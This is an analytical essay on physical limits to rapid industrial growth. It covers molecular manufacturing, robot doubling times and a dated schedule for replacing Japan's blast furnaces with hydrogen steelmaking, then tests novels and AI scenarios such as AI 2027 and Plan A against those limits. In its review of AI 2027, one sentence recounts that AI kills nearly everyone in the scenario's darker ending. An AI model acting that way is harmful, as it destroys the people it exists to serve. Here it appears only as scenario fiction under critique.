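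In these figures, doubling time rises roughly fivefold for every thousandfold increase in weight. A bacterium weighs about 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms and a rat about 0.3, and the rat takes about 3,000 times as long to double. At that rate, a fruit fly weighing a milligram should take two days, which fits. A 100-tonne organism would take more than two years, and whales take longer still. Large size therefore seems to slow doubling, at least in nature.

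A nanofactory might avoid that penalty. Freitas and Merkle discuss an observation by the engineer J. Storrs Hall that factories of this type don't scale the way living things do, because a factory twice as heavy contains twice as many fabricators working in parallel. For the same reason, the speeds that evolution reached are not a ceiling for machines, and are evidence only of what chemistry allows for organisms that live on food or sunlight.

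Microbes can't do most of what industry needs. Bacteria that double in minutes thrive only on certain foods and in narrow ranges of temperature and acidity. Binder points out that the fastest algae double every couple of hours, but cannot generate electricity, hold a large structure in shape or send energy over long distances. Life as a whole also grows much more slowly than the fastest-growing organisms. By Freitas's figures, its new growth each year equals only about 10% of its total weight, because light, water and nutrients run short.

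In their other argument, Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate learning curves. They start from a robot population that doubles in a year and assume that it could grow a billionfold, to 10<sup>14</sup>, before it ran out of energy. The doubling time ends at a few days if it falls tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in robots, and at a few hours if it falls tenfold for every thousandfold increase. Their fastest case gives less than a second, which is impossible for anything that has to move matter. These results vary too widely to show whether the final doubling time would be days or hours.

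The assumed number of robots is doubtful too. If each weighed 50 kilograms, 10<sup>14</sup> of them would weigh 5 trillion tonnes, as much as all life on Earth and 47 times the materials the world extracts in a year. Davidson and Hadshar say that robots could use common elements, as the human body does. But if the robots had the same share of carbon as the body, they would contain about as much carbon as all living things, so most of that carbon would have to come from coal, rock or seawater.

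The power supply would also have to grow as fast as the number of robots. A doubling time of one day requires an energy payback time of less than a day and a half, compared with about a year for today's solar farms. A doubling time of weeks is therefore a reasonable fast case for an economy with mature molecular manufacturing and long-distance power lines, and a doubling time of days is reasonable only if the economy could do without those lines. These estimates don't cover when, or whether, somebody will build the first fabricator.

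### Metals

A new material saves energy only if a small enough amount of it does the same job. The table divides the energy needed to make a kilogram of each present material by the energy needed to make a kilogram of diamond parts. The result is the most a diamond replacement could weigh, as a fraction of the original part's weight, without taking more energy to make.

| Material replaced | Energy today (MJ per kg) | Maximum weight at 500 MJ per kg | Maximum weight at 100 MJ per kg |
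|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 15% | 76% |
| Copper | 37 | 7% | 37% |
| Steel | 13 | 2.6% | 13% |
| Concrete | 0.8 | 0.16% | 0.8% |

Phoenix expects diamond products to be at least ten times lighter than ordinary ones of the same strength. At that ratio, they would save energy compared with aluminium even on Phoenix's pessimistic figure, but compared with steel only if manufacturers came close to Drexler's 100 MJ.

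Structural steel and aluminium are the metals that nanotechnology would be most likely to replace. Replacing all steel with a material that weighs a tenth as much would take 16 million table-top factories. Starting from a single factory, if the number doubled every 12 hours, there could in theory be that many in 12 days. But they would use almost 3 terawatts, a fifth of the world's present final energy use, and building that power supply would take far longer than copying the factories.

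Copper would lose some of its market. Very small motors work better with electric charge than with magnets, so they would need no copper windings or rare-earth magnets. Phoenix calculates that half a cubic millimetre of these motors could convert 200 kilowatts. Long power lines would still need a good conductor, probably aluminium or copper. Diamond burns in air at roughly 600–800°C, so furnaces, engines and anything that must survive a fire would still use metal or ceramics.

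### Cement

Concrete is the hardest material to replace. It takes so little energy to make that a diamond substitute would have to weigh less than 1% as much to save energy, even if diamond took only 100 MJ per kilogram to produce. A hollow diamond frame might be that light in a tall building, where most of the concrete only holds up other concrete. But dams, foundations and harbour walls need weight, and roads need bulk. Molecular manufacturing could still give cement makers better grinders and kilns, but turning limestone into cement would still release carbon dioxide.

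### Fuels

Cheap solar panels and batteries could displace most oil, gas and coal as sources of energy. Making fuel from air and water takes at least as much energy as the fuel later releases, about 43 MJ per kilogram for jet fuel, whatever the manufacturing method. Aircraft and ships might still burn synthetic fuel, but it would store solar energy rather than supply new energy.

The chemical industry might even grow. Phoenix's factory needs a steady supply of pure, energy-rich molecules, which today would come from natural gas or oil. Switching from steel to diamond would shift demand from iron mines to chemical plants until somebody developed a cheap way to take carbon from the air.

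### Food

Drexler's machines would make stiff solids in a vacuum, while food is made of many kinds of soft, wet molecules. Phoenix's design could not make a loaf of bread. Molecular manufacturing would change farming mainly by making greenhouses, pumps, water treatment and machinery cheaper, and crops would still take a season to grow.

Microbes are a better candidate for replacing farms. Eight billion people eat about 30 exajoules of food energy a year, less than 5% of world energy use. If microbes could turn a fifth of the electricity supplied into edible food, feeding everyone would take about 150 exajoules of electricity a year. At 40 watts per square metre, the solar panels would cover 120,000 square kilometres, compared with nearly 50 million square kilometres of farmland today. The tanks would need nitrogen, phosphorus and sterile conditions, and people would have to be willing to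 eat the food.

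## Turning the limits into a dated forecast

The limits described so far are measured in different units, such as tonnes of ore a year, days of energy payback and years in a queue, so turning them into a date requires a rule for combining them. Planners and forecasters use several such rules. This section uses the example of a plan to replace all of Japan's blast furnaces with plants that make iron with hydrogen.

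In a blast furnace, carbon from coke (baked coal) removes the oxygen from iron ore. A converter then blows oxygen through the resulting pig iron to make steel. In a hydrogen-based plant, hot hydrogen rises through a shaft full of ore pellets and carries the oxygen away as steam. An electric arc furnace then melts the solid product, direct reduced iron (DRI), into steel.

### What Japan would need

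Japan made 80.7 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026*. Oxygen converters made 74.2% of it, about 60 million tonnes. The blast furnaces that feed these converters produced 58.5 million tonnes of pig iron, which contains about 55 million tonnes of pure iron, the amount the new plants would have to supply. The quantities below combine these statistics with typical engineering values.

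**Hydrogen.** Removing the oxygen from Fe<sub>2</sub>O<sub>3</sub> takes three hydrogen molecules for every two iron atoms, or 54 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne of iron. Japan would therefore need 3 million tonnes of hydrogen a year. The world produced almost 1 million tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026*.

**Electricity.** An electrolyser uses about 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, which comes to 156 terawatt-hours (TWh, billion kilowatt-hours) a year. Heating the hydrogen, melting the iron and running the rest of the plant take roughly another 0.9 megawatt-hours per tonne of steel, or 54 TWh. The total of 210 TWh is about a fifth of the electricity Japan generates now.

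**Electrolysers.** Japan would need 18 gigawatts (GW) of electrolysers if they ran without a break, or 36 GW if they ran on wind and solar power for half the hours in a year. The world had just over 4 GW in place at the end of 2025. Factories could make nearly 58 GW a year but made less than 5 GW in 2025, according to IEA estimates in Argus Media's *Green H2 electrolyser sector enters consolidation* (2026). At full output they could make the 36 GW in under eight months, so factory capacity is not the obstacle.

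**Ore.** Arc furnaces work poorly with waste rock, so hydrogen-based plants normally use pellets with at least 67% iron. Japan would need 82 million tonnes of these pellets a year. It imported 95.9 million tonnes of ore in 2025, but most of that was lower grade. The world outside India made 94 million tonnes of direct reduced iron in 2025, using about 130 million tonnes of ore. India is excluded because many of its producers use coal-fired kilns that accept ordinary ore. Japan would raise that demand outside India by nearly two-thirds.

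The largest shaft furnaces make about 2.5 million tonnes of DRI a year, so Japan would need 24 of them and about 30 large arc furnaces. At $1,000 per tonne of yearly steel capacity, the furnaces would cost $60 billion. Electrolysers at $2,000 per kilowatt would add $72 billion, and 60 GW of offshore wind at $4,000 per kilowatt would add $240 billion. The total would be $372 billion, or about 9% of Japan's annual GDP, with nearly two-thirds of it spent on wind farms.

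More scrap would make the job smaller. Japan exported 7.7 million tonnes of scrap in 2025, and melting it at home could replace about an eighth of the country's converter steel. Importing much more would be difficult because 42 countries now restrict scrap exports, according to the OECD.

### From a list of needs to a schedule

Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed the critical path method in the late 1950s to plan work on chemical plants. The planner lists every task, how long it takes and which other tasks have to finish before it can start. The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that takes the most time in total, and that total is the shortest time the project can take.

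Delays add up when tasks must be done in sequence, but when tasks run in parallel, only the longest delay affects the finish date. For example, a four-year wait for electrolysers doesn't further delay a plant that won't have ore for seven years.

Subtracting a project's lead time from its target date also gives the deadline for deciding to build it. The IEA warns that more than 100 GW of announced electrolysers could become impossible to bring online by 2030 unless companies decide to build them before the end of 2027.

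A programme of many plants also depends on how much of each input arrives every year:

finish = years to first delivery + amount needed / amount added each year.

The table applies this to Japan under three assumptions. The delivery times and yearly additions are illustrative, and each column assumes that its technology is available when the programme starts.

| Input | Today's practice (years) | Strong AI, human labour (years) | Full automation (years) |
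|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 210 TWh a year | 5 + 210/10 = 26 | 4 + 210/14 = 19 | 1.5 + 210/100 = 3.6 |
| Electrolysers, 36 GW | 4 + 36/4 = 13 | 3 + 36/6 = 9 | 1 + 36/36 = 2 |
| Suitable ore, 82 million tonnes a year | 7 + 82/8 = 17.3 | 5.5 + 82/10 = 13.7 | 4 + 82/30 = 6.7 |
| Shaft furnaces, 24 | 5 + 24/2 = 17 | 4 + 24/3 = 12 | 1.5 + 24/12 = 3.5 |
| **All ready** | **26** | **19** | **6.7** |

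With today's practice, electricity is the binding constraint. Adding 10 TWh a year for steel alone is ambitious, because the 5 to 6 GW of solar panels that Japan has installed in a typical recent year generate only about 7 TWh. A programme that started at the beginning of 2027 would finish at the beginning of 2053. Most blast furnaces would need a new lining by then, and that is the cheapest time to close them.

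Electricity remains the binding constraint. Strong AI shortens planning and helps crews get more done, but people still put up the turbines and connect the cables. The table assumes that these crews add 40% more power each year. That is between the roughly 12% gain that Binder's figures suggest for better-run plants and the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect for workers directed by AI.

With full automation, robots could install about 80 GW of solar panels a year, or 13% of what the world installed in 2025. Ore supply then becomes the main limit, because regulators and landowners still take time to approve a mine. The next table shows the finishing time when one input changes.

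| Change | Today's practice | Strong AI, human labour | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 years | 19 years | 6.7 years |
| Twice as many electrolysers each year | 26 | 19 | 6.7 |
| Twice as much new electricity each year | 17.3 | 13.7 | 6.7 |
| First ore arrives five years later | 26 | 19 | 11.7 |
| Plants can use ordinary ore | 26 | 19 | 3.6 |

A five-year dispute over a mine would not change the completion date under today's practice, but it would add five years to the automated programme. New power supply affects the completion date under today's practice but not with full automation. Adding a smelting furnace to separate the waste rock would let plants use ordinary ore, which would save three years with full automation but no time under today's practice.

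Japan could also import half of its iron as briquettes from countries with more sun and wind. This would cut its electricity needs by about 40% and let the programme finish as early as doubling the yearly additions to its electricity supply would. But the exporters would then need the electricity, so imports would bring the forecast date forward much less for the world than for Japan.

An ordinary critical-path schedule leaves out competition for the same equipment. Data-centre developers want the same transformers, and if every buyer's schedule assumes a free production slot, most of the schedules are wrong. Such a schedule also assumes that companies will decide to build. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $280 per tonne of steel, so private companies would be unlikely to start without subsidies, a carbon price or customers willing to pay extra. Worldwide,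 the low-emissions hydrogen capacity that companies committed to build fell in 2025 to less than 0.8 million tonnes a year. The IEA says that insufficient demand and regulatory barriers make the next few years uncertain outside China.

### Uncertain and linked delays

Every duration in the table is a single number, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose a plant needs four inputs, each equally likely to take two years or four. A schedule based on averages gives three years, but the plant has to wait for the last input. If the delays are independent, the chance that all four arrive within two years is one in 16, and the average wait is almost 3.9 years.

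Now suppose that a shortage of electricians is equally likely to delay all four inputs or none of them, so the wait is either four years or two. A forecaster who treated the delays as independent would put the chance of a four-year wait at 94%, when it is 50%.

Linked delays also widen the range when tasks follow one another. If *n* tasks each have a standard deviation of *σ* years and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the total has a standard deviation of

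*σ* × √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

Ten tasks that average two years each take 20 years in total. If each task has a standard deviation of one year and the delays are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 3.2 years, and a 90% range runs from about 15 to 25 years. If the delays have a correlation of 0.5, the range widens to about 8 to 32 years. Large projects share interest rates, suppliers, permit offices and governments, so a correlation of zero is rarely a good assumption.

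A forecast based on the average yearly addition will also be too early if the additions are uncertain. Suppose Japan is equally likely to add 6, 10 or 14 TWh a year under today's practice. The programme would take 40, 26 or 20 years, an average of 28.7. Using the average addition of 10 TWh gives 26 years, because adding 4 TWh a year less lengthens the programme by 14 years, while adding 4 TWh more shortens it by only 6.

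### Growth caps in energy models

Energy-system models usually look for the cheapest mix of technologies that meets demand and an emissions target. Without further limits, the cheapest new technology could take over the whole market in a single year. Modellers prevent this with a growth cap such as

capacity next year ≤ (1 + *r*) × capacity this year + *s*,

where *r* is the fastest yearly growth they allow and *s* is a small amount that lets a technology start from nothing.

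If the world starts with 4 GW of electrolysers and *s* is 1 GW a year, adding the 36 GW that Japan needs would take 8.8 years with *r* at 20%, 4.8 years at 50% and three years at 100%. Capacity doubled in 2025, but the roughly 2.5 GW under construction for 2026 would add only about 60%. All three figures assume that Japan gets every new electrolyser in the world.

A growth cap is convenient because one number represents the limits set by factories, skilled workers, permits and finance. But because the number combines these limits, modellers can't use it to tell which one to relax. They also usually choose *r* from past build-outs in which people did the work, so it doesn't account for what robots would change.

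The results also depend on what happens in other sectors. *Little to lose* (2024) models the European energy system under many scenarios to find hydrogen targets that make sense in most of them. If land transport switches to electricity five years earlier or later, the target for 2040 moves by about 10 million tonnes of hydrogen, more than three times what Japan's steelworks would need.

### Simulation with uncertain inputs

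A forecaster can try thousands of growth rates instead of choosing one. Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues did this for hydrogen made with renewable electricity in *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (2022). They assumed that electrolyser capacity follows an S-shaped curve, and for each simulation they drew the starting capacity, the early growth rate and the eventual demand from ranges of plausible values. The share of simulations in which capacity reaches a given level by a given year is an estimate of the probability that it will.

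Even if green hydrogen grew as fast as wind and solar power have, they found at least a 75% chance that it would supply less than 1% of final energy in the European Union until 2030, and worldwide until 2035. In the middle half of their results for 2040, it supplied between 3.2% and 11.2% of the EU's final energy. In their simulations of emergency growth, comparable to wartime production, the breakthrough came considerably earlier.

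The starting capacity depends on how many announced projects companies finish. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2024) found that at most 15% of the electrolyser capacity announced for 2023 would be completed that year. The IEA's total for all low-emissions hydrogen production announced for 2030 fell by 10 million tonnes in a year, to 27 million. If 15% of that succeeded, output would be about 4 million tonnes, close to the 4.3 million that companies have firmly committed to produce.

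A simulation gives a reliable range only if its inputs cover what could happen. If no run includes robots that build power stations, a million runs won't show their effect. The simulation also has to sample linked inputs jointly. For example, a government that subsidises electrolysers raises both their growth rate and the demand for hydrogen, so sampling the two separately would make very fast and very slow outcomes look too rare.

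### What forecasters expect

Surveys can cover things that engineering models leave out, such as politics and the chance of an unexpected invention. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of US GDP growth with and without a condition about AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

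With no scenario assumed, the median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can assist in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. In that scenario, experts expected growth of around 4%, and the economists among them expected 3.5%, which would double GDP in 20 years. The economists gave the scenario a 14% chance.

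These answers don't directly contradict Binder's doubling time of about a year. The scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents were told that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use. The scenario also covers only "most" tasks, so the remaining human work could still hold back growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will exist, so a firm arrival date would resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement.

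For that arrival date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the median expert sees a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

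Multiplying the two answers gives a roughly 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The definition excludes physical work, so at best these dates apply to the "strong AI, human labour" column in the steel example. They would be far too early for full automation if robots turn out to be the harder problem.

Forecasts about robots are more limited. As of July 2026, 112 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new…*). Unitree already sells a humanoid for less than that, so the outcome depends mostly on whether such a robot can learn from video. Putting one on sale would also fall far short of creating a robot workforce. A professional forecaster commenting on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* points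 out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots.

### Putting a date on the steel programme

Suppose Japan starts in 2027 with today's methods and speeds up when better ones arrive. By the start of 2039 it would have 70 of the 210 TWh. If strong AI arrived then and raised yearly additions to 14 TWh, the programme would finish in 2049 instead of 2053. If strong AI arrived in 2050, the median year in the expert survey, the programme would finish only about a year early, because most of the work would already be done.

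Full automation in 2040 would bring the finish forward to early 2044. Robot-built mines would not produce ore until 2044, when the ordinary programme would already supply 80 of the 82 million tonnes. A country that waited until 2040 to start would finish in late 2046, so starting early would save more than two years even if robots later do the work far faster.

All of these dates depend on a decision in 2027 to replace every furnace. If a forecaster gives that decision a 10% chance, the chance of finishing by 2053 is at most 10% plus the chance that a later start with better technology still meets that date. The forecaster has to base the 10% on a judgment about Japanese politics, steel prices and carbon policy, because it can't be calculated from the schedule.

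### Common errors and how to spot them

Most of the errors below make change look too fast.

| Error | Sign of it | In the steel example |
|---|---|---|
| Taking reserves for supply | A total in tonnes where the argument needs tonnes a year | Iron ore is plentiful, but suitable new supply grows by only 8 to 30 million tonnes a year |
| Extending a growth rate past its limit | The last few years of the projection need more than the market or grid can provide | After ten yearly doublings, 4 GW of electrolysers would need more power than the world now generates |
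| Giving a technical possibility as a date | Nobody in the forecast decides, pays or starts | "6.7 years after full automation" turns into "2033" |
| Taking factory capacity for output | A capacity figure with no rate of use | Factories that could make 58 GW a year made less than 5 GW |
| Counting announcements as plants | The forecast equals the sum of all announced projects | At most 15% of the electrolysers announced for 2023 would be ready that year |
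| Speeding up the wrong step | The total falls by as much as the improved step | Faster electrolyser deliveries don't change the finishing date |
| Promising one supply to several buyers | Each industry's plan works alone, but together they exceed world output | Steelworks and data centres both count on the same transformers |
| Dropping the condition | A survey result appears without its "if" | Growth of 4% belongs to the rapid scenario, which economists consider unlikely |

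Other errors make change look too slow. One is adding up delays that run at the same time, which would give 73 years for today's practice instead of 26. A total that equals the sum of every duration is a sign of this error. Another is assuming constant yearly additions for decades, the mistake in the IEA's old solar forecasts. A sign of this one is a straight line on a chart of total capacity when yearly additions have been rising. The straight line may still be right, but the forecaster should be able to name the limit that stops yearly additions from growing. In Japan's case, that could be a fixed number of ships that can install offshore turbines, and the forecast should change once a shipyard takes orders for more.

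## Checking scenarios and fiction for missing limits

The steel forecast gives the year in which enough ore arrives, but not who decides to send it or what they want in return. Novelists and scenario writers have to address these questions because their plots need people who own whatever is scarce and people who are waiting for it. Writers can be careless with quantities, though, so the calculations used so far can also test their stories.

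### Who controls the Feed

In Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* (1995), people make food, clothes and furniture in matter compilers, a fictional form of molecular manufacturing. The compilers depend on a central plant, the Source, which filters air and seawater into pure molecules. A network of lines called the Feed carries the molecules to each compiler. Public compilers give out basic goods free, but whoever runs the Feed can cut people off, and rebels in the novel attack its lines. Other characters want the Seed, a technology that would let people grow what they need without a central supply. The Feed's owners fear that the Seed would also let anyone make weapons.

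Stephenson takes feedstock seriously but gives energy much less attention. Suppose each person makes 10 kilograms of goods a day at Drexler's 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. That would take about 12 kilowatts per person, nearly five times the world's present energy use per person. In a city like Shanghai, with 25 million people on 6,300 square kilometres, the waste heat would average 46 watts per square metre. At Phoenix's 500 MJ per kilogram, the waste heat would exceed the sunlight falling on the city.

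The Seed would have to collect its own carbon and energy. Making diamond parts would take about 133 MJ per kilogram, including the energy to free the carbon from carbon dioxide. With 100 square metres of solar panels, growing a house with a tonne of these parts would take about a year. The Seed could grow more panels first, but they would need more land, so people who no longer depended on the Feed's owners might depend on landowners instead.

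### Supply and labour on Mars

In Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy *Red Mars*, *Green Mars* and *Blue Mars* (1992–1996), the first hundred settlers have capable robots and equipment that landed ahead of them. Skilled people are scarcer, and everyone wants help from Nadia, the engineer who builds the first settlement. Later, large companies build a space elevator to export metals and bring in workers. Whoever controls the elevator controls both, and rebels bring it down during a revolution. Robinson assumes that the hardest technical problem, making a material strong enough for a cable tens of thousands of kilometres long, has been solved.

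Ships can make an efficient voyage from Earth to Mars only about every 26 months. If a colony makes 98% of its own equipment, 1,000 tonnes of imported parts per voyage support at most 50,000 tonnes of new equipment. A part that breaks just after a ship leaves Earth could take almost three years to replace.

In the later books, characters also dispute how many migrants Mars must accept from a crowded Earth. Earth's population now grows by about 70 million a year, so ships would have to take more than 190,000 people a day to keep the population constant. Migration on any plausible scale could change Mars completely without relieving the crowding on Earth.

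### Taking Mercury apart

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of a family while machines dismantle the inner planets and turn them into computers around the Sun. Stross treats communication as a limit. His machine minds stay close to the Sun because links to distant places carry too little data. He gives less attention to the energy needed to take a planet apart.

Mercury, the smallest planet, is the easiest case. Pulling apart a uniform sphere of mass *M* and radius *R* against its own gravity takes

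*E* = 3*GM*<sup>2</sup>/(5*R*),

where *G* is the gravitational constant. For Mercury this is about 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, or 5.4 MJ per kilogram, less than half of what it takes to make a kilogram of steel. But Mercury has an enormous number of kilograms. About 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight fall on it, so even machines that used all of that light perfectly would need 336,000 years.

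Collectors in orbit around the Sun could also catch light that would have missed the planet, so their number can keep growing. If their power starts at *P* and grows at a rate *g*, the time needed is

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gE*/*P*).

| Doubling time of the collectors | Starting with 1 gigawatt | Starting with all the sunlight on Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 57 trillion years | 336,000 years |
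| 10 years | 418 years | 145 years |
| 1 year | 45 years | 18 years |
| 16 days | 2.2 years | 1 year |

If power doubles every year, starting with 170 million times less adds only 27 years. Earth would take more than 100 times as much energy as Mercury, but that adds only about seven doublings. Stross's machines could therefore get enough energy within a few decades if their collectors doubled about every year.

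Other limits would then become more important. With yearly doublings, about two-thirds of Mercury's mass would leave in the final year. Each second, machines would remove an average of 7 trillion tonnes, 65 times what the world now extracts in a year. The digging and launching machines would therefore have to multiply as fast as the collectors. If a tenth of the launch energy became heat on the planet and the surface had to stay below about 730°C, radiating the heat away would take some 1,300 years. Most of that wait could be avoided if the launched rock carried the heat away, which would make the rock about 500°C hotter.

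*The Wealth of Planets*, a short story in Communications of the ACM, presents the same project as an investment pitch. The speaker recommends Mercury partly because the Moon has just introduced zoning rules, so the story does include an institutional limit. He claims that Mercury's 10<sup>16</sup> kilograms of uranium and thorium would yield more than 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, enough to blow the planet apart. Multiplying that mass by fission's yield of about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules per kilogram gives only 8 × 10<sup>29</sup> joules, less than half of what he needs.

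### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

Scenarios about AI policy need the same checks, because readers may take their dates as forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, or AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. In both of its endings, the two governments set up special economic zones in 2028, where they waive most regulations and AI tells human workers exactly what to install. In the darker ending, the zones make a million robots a month by the end of that year.

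The other ending gives more detail about how this starts. An AI company buys a tenth of American car factories, enough to make perhaps 100,000 robots a month, and expects total output to reach a million a month by mid-2028. AI designs robots faster than anyone can build them, so equipment and assembly limit production. The Pentagon gets the first robots, ahead of other employers.

Denain and Rivière (2026) provide figures to test this in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They find that robot and car factories make similar numbers of units per square foot, so making a million robots a month would take about as much floor space as the entire American car industry. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months, while building a new factory takes more than two years in most Western countries. In the scenario, AI directs the conversion, which is about five times as fast as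 in the Second World War.

Parts are another limit. Reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints, currently limit world production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making twelve million a year would take 24 times as many of the scarcest types of reducer. Denain and Rivière think an increase of 10 to 30 times is plausible by 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027, so *AI 2027* needs the increase about two years earlier than they estimate.

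Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. To reach 12 million a year by the end of 2028, they would have to double output every four and a half months, compared with every six months recently. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030. (Binder cites a doubling time of 10 to 16 months from their work, but that is how fast production of established types of robot could grow in such a surge, not how fast it has grown.) This doesn't refute *AI 2027*, because the estimate assumes human managers and leaves out robots that build robots. The scenario's million robots also include vehicles and factory machines. A far more cautious participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

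The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues puts the robot economy's doubling time at about a year. One of their reasons is that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes more than its own weight in cars each year. This argument is weak because steelworks and parts makers produce most of that weight, and the comparison leaves out their plants. Binder's figures include those plants and give a doubling time of 1.2 to 1.7 years if the economy reinvests everything, so the scenario's figure is only slightly too short.

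Its treatment of raw materials is less convincing. The zones first buy from existing mines and scrap old equipment. Later, AI finds new deposits and robots mine the seabed. By early 2030, robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. But a copper mine usually takes 2.4 years to build, so one started when the zones open in mid-2028 would produce nothing until late 2030. By then, in this ending, AI has killed nearly everyone. This timeline would require much faster mine construction or a very large stock of scrap.

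Rare earths would give that plot a more immediate conflict. Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* estimates that making 10 million robots a year would take about 12% of the existing supply of heavy rare earths. After three doublings of production, the robots would need nearly all of it. China dominates the refining, so the American build-up would depend on export licences from its rival.

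### Robot permits in *Plan A*

The same group, AI Futures Project, has since moved its dates back. In its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, also known as *Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, about two years later than in *AI 2027*, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, and the group gives it or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

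In the Plan A scenario, governments deliberately set the binding limit on growth. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the scenario, they confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let the production of robots and computing power grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, and companies must wait if they don't have permits, which cost about $200,000 per robot. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains why neither the United States nor China would want to leave growth uncapped. If their economies started at the same size and grew by 150% a year in the United States and 100% in China, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years.

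The reviewer suspects that the permit price is too low, and Binder's figures support this. A $30,000 robot that replaces four workers saves $280,000 a year, which would cover the cost of the robot and the permit in ten months. Buyers would bid more for permits until wages fell. The permit price is a scarcity rent, and the scenario uses the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend.

A cap raises prices only if factories could otherwise exceed it. If the 80 million is the total number of robots in use, and that total quadruples in the last year, 60 million of them are new. If the new robots were all humanoids like those in Denain and Rivière's estimate, they would need 360 million planetary reducers, 120 times what the world now makes. A shortage of reducers might then keep production below the cap, and the permits would be nearly worthless.

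The GDP figures also need checking against physical limits. A reader's comment on the announcement quotes a footnote in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach 4,000 terawatts, two-thirds of what solar panels on all the world's land could deliver. GDP also includes software and services, so someone using the 200-fold figure in a story about steel or cement would have to decide how much of the growth is physical.

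*Cap and trade question AI 2040* objects that tight limits would drive businesses into a shadow economy. This is a bigger problem for robots than for chips, because only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, while the gear reducers in robot joints don't need clean rooms and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. The countries would also have to agree on how to set the initial caps. The reviewer expects the United States to oppose caps based on existing robot numbers, while caps based on population would reduce China's lead.

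Kokotajlo also expects people's own pace to limit social change. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that AI advisers could speed it up, but not to the speed at which AI thinks. Even so, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario.

### A procedure for writers

A writer can build a limit into a plot in four steps, illustrated here with an invented country where robots build solar farms in weeks.

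1. Pick the binding constraint by asking what would arrive last if every order went out today. Here it is large transformers.
2. State its number as an amount per year. The only factory makes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 300, so a new customer waits three years.
3. Decide who controls it and who waits. The factory's owner sells early places in the queue. A steelmaker buys one, and a town with failing water pumps waits longer.
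4. Let it change. Robots triple the factory's output, and the wait falls to a year. But the grid office can approve only 150 connections a year, so unused transformers pile up and the steelmaker starts courting the grid office instead.

A scenario's dates need a separate check. If steel output doubled every year and all the iron came from ore, today's iron reserves would run out within six years. A story that covers a longer period would need scrap, poorer ore, another material or slower growth.
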